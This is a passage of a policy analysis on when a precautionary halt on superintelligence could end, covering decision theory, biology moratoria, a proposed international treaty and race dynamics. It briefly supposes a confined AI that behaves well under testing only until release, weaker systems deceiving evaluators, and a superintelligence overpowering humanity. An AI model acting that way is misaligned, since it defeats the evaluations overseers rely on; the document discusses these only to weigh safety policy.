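Narrowing the threat in this way is hard to defend, because it means ignoring a war that kills a billion people. The tests also allow the opposite conclusion. A version of the principle that required historical precedents as evidence would recommend building a medical superintelligence as a precaution against pandemics, and it would not recommend against building one, because AI has never caused a catastrophe on that scale. Steel can reject this version because he also requires that uncertainty not become an excuse for inaction, and a demand for precedents would excuse inaction on every new threat. But many versions require evidence somewhere between a precedent and a credible mechanism, and the consistency test doesn't determine which one to use.

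### Ranking catastrophe first

We can also avoid paralysis by comparing how likely a catastrophe is under each option, rather than asking only whether one is possible. Under a lexical version of the principle, we choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider other benefits only to break ties. If we can compare the probabilities, at least one option always has the lowest, so the rule can't forbid everything.

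The lexical version also sets a threshold for ending the wait if a safe superintelligence would prevent other catastrophes. Suppose safety research lowers the probability that a launch causes extinction by 0.5 percentage points a year, while other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year. Another year of waiting reduces the total risk, so we wait. Once research slows to less than about 0.1 points a year, we launch. If there were no other dangers, we would wait as long as research made any progress, however many patients died in the meantime.

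The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. In his formulation, if one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the fatal outcomes are equally bad, we should prefer the less dangerous act. He proved that this conflicts with the following conditions taken together:

- Total order. We can rank all the acts consistently from best to worst.
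- Dominance. We never prefer an act to one that is at least as good in every state.
- The Archimedean condition. If a worse non-fatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of the fatal outcome exactly compensates.

Suppose one research program has a 2% chance of causing extinction and otherwise cures ageing, while another also risks extinction but otherwise cures only cancer. Under the Archimedean condition, the cancer program is exactly as good as the ageing program at some lower chance of extinction, perhaps 1.5%. But Peterson's version of the principle requires us to prefer the cancer program at that chance because it is less likely to be fatal, which contradicts the two being equally good.

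Defenders reject the Archimedean condition. In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) argues that some outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning that we cannot weigh them on a common scale, so there may be no exact compensation. He also objects to Peterson's formulation of the principle. That objection seems right for the legal texts, because neither Principle 15 nor the Commission's guidelines require officials to prefer every reduction in risk, however small.

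The conflict remains even if we allow for incommensurable outcomes. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart no longer requires every pair of options to be comparable and considerably weakens the Archimedean condition, but still obtains impossibility results. A strictly lexical rule avoids Peterson's contradiction by dropping the Archimedean condition altogether.

That rule is consistent but extreme. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that, without an exception, any increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. If delaying a cure by a year lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion, the rule would require the delay.

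We could make an exception for small increases in risk, or for any increase that leaves the total risk below an acceptable level. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that each kind of exception violates a condition that a good rule should satisfy. Small increases can add up, since a hundred increases of 0.01 percentage points raise the risk by a full point. If the acceptable level is 1%, a modest benefit could justify going from 0.1% to 0.9%, while no benefit could justify going from 0.99% to 1.01%. This cutoff is arbitrary, as a speed limit is, but it gives officials a definite point at which to stop waiting.

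### Outcomes that nobody listed

The paralysis argument concerns dangers we can name, but a superintelligent system might also do something nobody has thought of. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued in 2013 that unforeseen possibilities could justify precaution. If we understand one option well but the other is open to surprises, and most surprises are unpleasant, then an analysis of only the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is.

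In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) work out when this argument succeeds. They give each state of the world a degree of membership, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, so we can raise one state's degree without lowering another's. In their version of minimax regret, we multiply the regret in each state by that state's degree and choose the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

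This corrects a fault in ordinary minimax regret. In Table B with the fallible test, never launching was the best choice under that rule, no matter how rarely the test missed an unsafe system. Suppose we give a missed danger a degree of 0.1 and the other two states a degree of 1. The largest weighted regret of waiting for the test falls from 1,000 to 100, while that of never launching stays at 200 and that of launching now stays at 1,000. We should therefore wait for the test and launch if the system passes. Never launching becomes the better choice only if the missed danger has a degree above 0.2.

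Weighting outcomes by their degree of possibility doesn't fix maximin. If all the outcomes have positive values, an outcome of 1,000 in a state with a degree of possibility of only 0.01 counts as 10. The least possible states would then have the most influence on the choice.

Dominitz and Manski add a residual state, which stands for everything that nobody has listed. We don't know what any option is worth in this state, but we may be able to set limits on how much better one option is than another. Let *m* be the degree of membership of the residual state, and suppose that in it the familiar option is better than the new one by at least *l* and at most *u*, where *l* is not negative. If the new option looks better on the listed states alone, the familiar option still wins in these cases:

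- Under weighted minimax regret, if *m* × *u* exceeds the familiar option's largest weighted regret in the listed states.
- Under a weighted sum of values, if *m* × *l* exceeds the new option's weighted advantage in the listed states.

We can apply both rules to launching now and never launching in the original Table B, with a degree of 1 for a safe system and 0.1 for an unsafe one. The weighted sum favors launching by 1 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Weighted minimax regret also favors launching, because its largest weighted regret is 100, compared with 200 for never launching. Now suppose we give a degree of *m* to something unforeseen happening, in which case never launching would be better by between 200 and 1,000. Weighted minimax regret switches to never launching once *m* exceeds 0.2. The weighted sum favors launching if *m* is below 0.1 and never launching if it is above 0.5, and gives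 no definite answer in between.

These results depend on the assumption that surprises favor the familiar option. But launching might also bring benefits that nobody has imagined. If the difference could be anything from 1,000 in favor of never launching to 1,500 in favor of launching, the residual state never changes which option either rule selects. Never launching also may not be the familiar option, since nobody has experienced a world that suppresses a powerful technology for centuries.

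The model gives a threshold for *m*, but it is unclear what evidence would lower *m*. To update the degree of a listed state by Bayes' rule, we need to know how likely a test result is in that state. Nobody can say how likely a result is in a state that consists of everything they haven't thought of. A long series of weaker AI systems without surprises might persuade officials to lower *m*, but they can't use the model to work out by how much. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to assign a degree to this state at all.

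### Two proposals for American agencies

In 2022, Farber and Phillips-Robins each proposed changes to the White House's guidance on how agencies should analyze regulations. Both thought agencies neglected catastrophes, but they disagreed about cost-benefit analysis.

Phillips-Robins objects that the precautionary principle requires officials to act but doesn't specify what they should do or how much they should spend. He would have agencies report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates of the probabilities. He would also have them make a plausible case in words, because if they relied on numbers alone, anyone who could describe a large enough disaster could justify almost any expense. For example, the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of extinction is $600 trillion, so a policy that lowered the probability of extinction by one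 in a million would be worth $600 million.

Farber thinks cost-benefit analysis is inadequate when nobody can defend the probabilities. He suggests an "α-precautionary principle", which uses the Hurwicz rule to take a weighted average of the best and worst plausible cases. In his example, one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion. An official who gave the worse model 70% of the weight would treat the harm as $7.3 billion. Because the best case counts too, officials have to consider what they would lose by banning a technology, so the principle doesn't lead to paralysis.

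Farber's approach has the advantage of making officials state how pessimistic they are, which a poorly supported probability might conceal. For AI, much depends on what they average. If they treat extinction itself as the worst case, better safety tests will change nothing until extinction becomes too implausible to consider. If they instead use the model that gives extinction the highest probability, each informative test can reduce the estimated harm, and the waiting can end. Under Phillips-Robins's approach, the waiting ends when the expected benefits of launching exceed the expected costs, provided that officials can also defend the decision in words.

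### Which versions let the waiting end

| Version | Can it forbid every option? | What would end the waiting? |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 15 | No | It states no condition |
| Commission's guidelines | No | The risk becomes acceptable, at a level that politicians choose |
| Catastrophe version | Yes | Nothing, because it forbids waiting too |
| Steel's version | No, if some precaution passes the consistency test | The threat no longer meets the chosen standard of evidence |
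| Lexical version | No, if we can compare the probabilities | Waiting no longer lowers the total risk of catastrophe |
| Weighted minimax regret | No | The bad states have low enough degrees of membership |

The Commission's guidelines come closest to a workable rule for superintelligence. They require officials to consider the costs of a ban and to review it as the science develops. They don't set a threshold for acceptable risk, but a legislature could, for example by permitting a launch once the upper end of the probability range for catastrophe falls below 1%.

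A precautionary rule could require developers to produce the evidence. According to *The precautionary principle*, a summary on the EU's legal website, EUR-Lex, European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but businesses that want to sell medicines, pesticides or food additives must do the scientific work first. A developer of superintelligence would have to get most of that evidence from weaker or confined systems.

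## Moratoria on dangerous biology and how they ended

Scientists and governments have halted biological research several times because of dangers whose probability nobody knew. These halts give some evidence on whether precautions become permanent. A halt on some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms ended after seven months. A pause in American funding for work that makes viruses more dangerous lasted three years, but the government has since brought in stricter rules. The halt on mirror life, which nobody has built yet, may never end.

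### Recombinant DNA

By 1973, biologists could cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. They usually copied the result inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published that July, asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

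- Giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such bacteria did not already carry.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

The letter asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. In the DNA Learning Center interview *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*, Berg recalled that nobody could claim every experiment was dangerous and denied that the group had called for a general halt.

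The signatories admitted that they were worried about a potential risk and had few data to demonstrate it. They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the deferral.

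In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote of "our ignorance" of the probability that the dangers would materialize. The participants nevertheless agreed that most of the work should resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk.

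| Estimated risk | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals or animal viruses | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
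| High | Making a highly virulent germ resistant to useful antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

The participants expected the weakened bacteria to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. Suitable strains were not ready yet, so anyone who wanted to copy mammalian DNA had to wait. Three kinds of experiment stayed off limits altogether: copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make harmful products.

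Asilomar replaced the moratorium with a ranking of experiments by how dangerous they seemed, so nobody had to say how likely a disaster was. The obvious weakness is that many of the people who judged the safeguards adequate wanted to do the experiments themselves.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, took over that judgement in June 1976. Its rules were stricter than Asilomar's, according to *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, and they barred researchers from deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment. But they applied only to researchers NIH supported, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out.

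Better evidence arrived after the halt had ended. In 1977, specialists in infectious disease concluded that inserting DNA could not turn the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into the bacterium, exposed mice to the altered bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules from the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The ban on releasing altered organisms also ended, and in 1987 a company sprayed altered bacteria on a California strawberry field to protect the plants from frost.

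### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a germ so it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Researchers hope to learn how viruses might evolve and to design vaccines in advance. Critics fear that an altered virus will escape.

In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more virulent in mammals. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy for overseeing such work, which it could do without learning anything more about the danger. The consultants who assessed the risks mostly compared those of altered viruses with those of natural ones, because the records of laboratory accidents were too poor for a good estimate of the absolute risk.

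The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department set up a panel to review proposed experiments before funding them. The panel had to consider whether a safer method could answer the same question, whether the laboratory could do the work safely, and whether the benefits justified the risks. This was cost-benefit analysis without agreed probabilities, so two equally careful panels could reach opposite decisions about the same experiment.

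The new process did not settle the dispute. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, written by founding members of the government's biosecurity advisory board, reports that well-informed people often failed to agree because weighing risks against benefits involves value judgments. The Covid-19 pandemic made the disagreement worse, since some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory and others think the evidence points to an animal origin.

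In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The resulting policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment. If research only might produce one of these outcomes, an independent board must first find that it falls outside the ban.

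Better containment can't lift this ban, although it counted in an experiment's favor under the 2017 process. Researchers must now submit a plan that ensures nobody does the dangerous version. The policy also sets a rough probability threshold. An outcome counts as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and doesn't count if they think it possible but highly unlikely. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic has the same purpose and is just as vague.

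The policy is also unclear about benefits. It declares that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", but in a footnote it directs officials to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict (Huxiu 2026, *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial*). Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology raised a mild version of the paralysis objection, describing a ban on research that helps to detect and treat disease as a risk in itself (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

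The 2025 suspension continues until agencies finish the administrative work of issuing guidance and setting up the new review system. The policy's last deadlines fall in January 2027. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that 40 projects were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The ban itself has no stated condition for ending, though officials must review the policy at least every four years.

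### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed units and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but experts think a living mirror organism is 10 to 30 years away (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

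In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to build mirror bacteria, argued that nobody should. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that immune systems recognize germs partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might largely fail to notice mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. The group could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They gave no probability for this and called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

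"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" would lift the restraint only if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers. Berg's letter had accepted containment as an alternative to evidence, but this paper rejects it. Weakened mirror bacteria might evolve to overcome their weakness or escape through human error. Even if they never escaped, somebody else could copy the method or remove the safeguards fairly easily. The Asilomar rules dealt with accidents and would have been little use against a person who wanted to cause harm.

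The warning is close to maximin, and Rawls's conditions for using that rule fit mirror life much better than they fit AI. Nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is intolerable, and we would give up little by not making mirror bacteria, because chemists can make mirror molecules without them. Maximizing expected value leads to a similar conclusion. If mirror bacteria would gain us 0.01 and a catastrophe would lose 99, someone using this rule would make them only if confident that the probability of catastrophe was below about 0.01%, or one in ten thousand.

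Scientists have largely respected the warning. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, to their group's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Germany's biological safety committee examined the analysis independently and supported its main findings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) repeats the group's condition.

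Governments and funders have done less. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on misuse. The American policy of July 2026 goes further. It treats creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so federal money cannot pay for it. The policy does not cover private laboratories that receive no federal funds.

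The condition for lifting the restraint may be impossible to meet. Researchers can study some of the risk without building the organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins. The early results are not reassuring. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that antibiotics would bind less well to mirror bacteria.

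Other questions are harder to answer this way. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), participants disagreed about the threat and asked whether mirror organisms could survive in nature. Experiments on separate molecules can't fully settle that, and releasing a mirror bacterium to find out is what everyone wants to prevent. One speaker proposed agreeing on technical milestones at which researchers would stop and review the evidence. Another suggested that a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, might be the point not to pass. Nobody has settled who would decide that the evidence was good enough to resume work after a stop.

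### Comparing the halts with a halt on AI

| Halt | Rule implicitly followed | Condition for ending it | Who judges | Basis for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Wait, then match safeguards to risk | Better knowledge or adequate containment | Scientists, followed by NIH | Safeguards |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014–17 | Wait, then weigh each case | A new oversight policy | US government | A review procedure |
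| Gain-of-function ban, 2026 | Forbid realistic and serious threats | None stated | US government | Official opinion, if it changes |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Avoid the worst case | Compelling evidence of safety | Nobody named | Evidence about the danger |

None of these halts had a numerical probability as its threshold for ending. The two that ended did so when supervision replaced a ban. This should reassure people who fear that a pause on AI could never end, though two cases are weak evidence. Even if one precautionary halt in three became permanent, two halts picked at random would both end 44% of the time.

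Biologists working on recombinant DNA could also test the danger on a small scale. They could check whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory and use mice to find out whether a virus's DNA was still infectious. But a confined AI system that recognized a test might behave well only until its release, so passing the test would be much weaker evidence than the results in mice.

The biology moratoria also required little sacrifice. The 1974 halt covered two kinds of experiment for seven months, when the technique had no practical uses. The restraint on mirror life delays something that might be decades away anyway. The proposed halt on superintelligence would mean giving up far more, because companies are already competing to build it and patients might be waiting for the medicine it could bring. A larger sacrifice makes a halt harder to start and gives people a strong reason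 to end it early, so the danger might be a premature launch rather than an endless wait.

The table omits warnings that did not lead to a halt. According to Ireland, scientists first warned against creating mirror life in 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China later funded projects in the field, some as recently as 2019. Mirror life appears in the table only because the 2024 warning succeeded.

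## The proposed treaty to halt superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a worldwide halt, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, whose members would promise not to develop superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close superintelligence is, members would also avoid anything that materially advances toward it.

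Nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits computation and research instead:

- Countries ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used.
- American and Chinese inspectors must approve runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.
- Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it at a monitored site.
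- Researchers stop work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI systems, and research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would continue. The treaty would therefore preserve some of AI's medical benefits, but not whatever superintelligence would have added.

### How long the halt would last

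The treaty has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades". Members would hold a review conference every three years, but only an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could amend the treaty. Both would have to agree, so either could keep the ban in place forever, whatever the evidence showed. A technical body could adjust the limits on computation, but either country could veto any change.

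A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The remaining members could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence, so withdrawal would not be much use to a country that wants to do so.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages. The United States and China would start by tracking chips and making joint declarations, then set up secure communications, then negotiate and test limits. The full treaty would take effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, researchers would work on making superintelligence safe, and in the sixth the world would build it. The halt is meant to be temporary, but the treaty's articles contain no condition for ending it.

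### Why a 10% chance might be enough

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because societies already take stringent precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This argument doesn't rely on the view in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

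This argument relies on a high expected loss. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Under maximin, the 10% figure would be irrelevant because the rule doesn't use probabilities.

The comparison with nuclear power supports strict precautions better than it supports a ban, because many countries that regulate reactors strictly still build them. We also have to weigh the expected loss against the gains. In Table B, a safe superintelligence was worth 1,200, a future without one 1,000, and extinction 0. At a 10% risk, launching now has an expected value of 1,080, compared with 1,000 for never launching. Waiting ten years for a perfect test has an expected value of about 1,176. With these values, a 10% risk justifies a temporary halt but not a permanent one.

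The test doesn't have to be perfect for the halt to be worthwhile. If waiting ten years subtracts 5 from the value of a safe launch, researchers must learn to catch more than 4.5% of unsafe systems. If waiting fifty years subtracts 25, they must catch more than 22.5%.

Scher and colleagues defend a long halt on the grounds that nobody knows how hard alignment is, meaning getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Five years might or might not be enough. If a treaty permits a long halt, leaders could still end it early if alignment turns out to be easier. This option-value argument is weakened by the requirement that both powers agree to end the halt early, because one of them might refuse.

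### What would lift the ban

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest four possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, though they leave the details open.

| Suggested condition | What would show that it had been met | Could anyone observe this during the halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Years of success in solving alignment problems | Methods that reliably correct misbehavior in AI systems | Yes, in the systems the treaty permits |
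| Consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence | A survey of experts | Yes, but nobody could test the methods on a superintelligence |
| Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology | Inspections and attempts to evade the controls | Yes |
| A cautious development project under global monitoring | The project itself | Yes, if both powers authorize it |

The second condition is the hardest to meet. The technical body could allow training runs above the limit for safety evaluations, so researchers would not be confined to today's models. But they would still have to use weaker systems to infer how a superintelligence would behave, and those systems might be less able to deceive them. The halt could end only if experts came to trust that inference.

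Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI systems do alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might succeed if the companies were much more careful than they are today. But the first systems capable of such research may not solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. The researchers would also need to trust systems whose alignment was in doubt.

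A month before the draft appeared, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organization, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for building it. Surveys of scientists and public votes or opinion polls could show whether these conditions had been met, and could still be held during a halt.

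Requiring a broad consensus resembles applying maxmin expected utility to the range of experts' probabilities. "Broad" presumably lets us ignore a few of the most pessimistic experts, but the Statement doesn't specify how many. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers went up to 70%. If the break-even probability is 1%, someone who starts at 70% would accept a launch only after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 231. That standard is demanding, but it could in principle be met, unlike a requirement of certainty.

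Legislators have since proposed their own bans. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links bills in the United States and Britain to growing fears that AI systems will escape human control. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that an American bill Senator Bernie Sanders helped introduce in September 2026 would make the ban permanent. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban proposed by their colleague Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

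A permanent ban fits maximin if it prevents the catastrophe. It lacks the option value of a temporary halt, because no discovery about safety would end it. A later Congress could repeal the law but would have to choose its own standard for doing so.

### The cost of being wrong

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety decision well enough to make it. Officials are asked to set out the decision, how they have framed it, the system concerned, and the argument about its safety. The team, which included safety engineers, tried the method on *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version of the treaty that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version's first article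 is nearly the same as the November draft's.

| Decision | Cost if it is a mistake | How a country could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't sign, and keep developing AI | Human extinction | Sign later |
| Sign, and halt development | Lost economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and perhaps falling behind countries that don't sign or that cheat | Withdraw and resume development |

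A country can sign later only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened, although the last column makes the two decisions look equally reversible. Withdrawal would also be much harder under Scher and colleagues' draft, because the country would have to surrender its chips first.

Barrett and colleagues split the book's case for catastrophe into four claims: current methods can produce superintelligence, it would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower us, and the first such failure would be final. Someone who gave each claim a probability of only 56%, assuming the earlier ones were true, would still give all four together a probability of about 10%. But to justify signing a treaty, we also need to show that it is the best remedy and that we need it now. Barrett and colleagues think the book argues for these two claims much less fully.

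They also point out that this framing leaves out the safer systems that other training methods might produce and the catastrophes that people might cause by misusing AI well short of superintelligence. They don't recommend for or against signing, but they conclude that nobody can check claims about an unprecedented system against experience, so evaluators can judge only the quality of the reasoning, as in peer review. If that is right, expert consensus may be the best available condition for lifting the halt, even though experts can agree and still be wrong.

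### If a rival launches anyway

A country might also sign the treaty and still have its people killed by a superintelligence that someone else built. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps two years. Companies that slow their own work face the same problem.

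The next table uses the values from Table B. In the last state, our system is safe, the rival's is not, and launching ours first would protect everyone from the rival's.

| | Rivals obey, our system is unsafe | A rival would launch, all systems are unsafe | A rival would launch, only our system is safe | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch first | 0 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 1,000 |
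| Sign | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 |

Maximin no longer favors the treaty, because both choices can end in extinction. Minimax regret favors launching, but only because of the last state, in which only our system is safe. Without that state, signing would have no regret, because nothing we did could save us from a rival's launch if every system were unsafe. The choice under minimax regret therefore depends on whether we think only our system might be safe, and every country in a race may think that about its own.

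Neither rule accounts for how well enforcement works. Suppose a launch by anyone carries a 10% risk of extinction, and enforcement has an 80% chance of preventing all launches. Signing then lowers the risk from 10% to 2%, which greatly reduces the expected loss but doesn't change the worst outcome.

Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because advanced AI needs specialized chips. As MIRI explains, Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The largest cluster that could escape monitoring would perform about 10²² operations a week, so it would need nearly two years to reach the banned 10²⁴. Inspectors, satellites and whistleblowers would look for hidden clusters. Members would not sell chips to countries outside the treaty, which might also face sanctions if they pursued superintelligence. As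 a last resort, members could launch cyberattacks or military strikes against the facilities involved.

Such strikes could start a war, and Bostrom has listed other ways a pause can go wrong. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the record of their model, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea withdrew. The world has survived those failures but might not survive a single failure of this treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. The halt could then end without anyone meeting a safety condition.

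Governments could instead keep developing AI and pause once the danger is clearer, because more capable systems would give researchers better evidence about whether alignment methods keep working. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous system exists, governments must also control how people use it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring than controlling training does. More chips will also have spread by then, some perhaps to secret government sites.

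Better algorithms would also make a later halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a level of ability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level the treaty monitors. An unmonitored cluster that would have needed nearly two years could then do the work in three days. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, likewise urges governments to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot".

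### When a pause serves a country's own interest

Many critics think no treaty could hold because each country would gain by racing while the other paused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when that is true. In its model, two countries each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a system built by a racing country has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both countries *C*.

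Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and let *b* measure how much racing helps. If the rival pauses, a country does at least as well by pausing when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*b*)) × *Q* − 1

If the rival races, it does at least as well by pausing when

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (e^*b* − 1) × *Q* − 1

The next table gives the results when the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *b* is 1.5, as in the paper's main example. An outcome is stable if neither country would gain if it alone changed its choice.

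| Stable outcome | Evenly matched countries | Leader has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| The leader pauses and the other races | Never | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 3.6 |

If extinction is 99 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries pause without a treaty. A treaty is most useful in the second row, where each country would pause if it were sure the other would too. Inspections could provide that assurance. In the third row, the country that is behind would race even if it were sure the other would pause, so the treaty would have to make racing less attractive, for example through sanctions.

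A smaller prize also makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, evenly matched countries can sustain a pause once *C* reaches 0.8. Greater uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, because a country gains less by cutting corners.

Roussel and colleagues judge each choice by its expected value, with the probability of catastrophe fixed, so their model doesn't cover cases where that probability is unknown. A pause in the model also differs from the treaty's halt, because a country that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. The model therefore assumes that the safety problem gets solved, which is what the treaty's conditions for lifting the halt are supposed to establish. Roussel and colleagues also expect a stable pause to be less likely with more countries.

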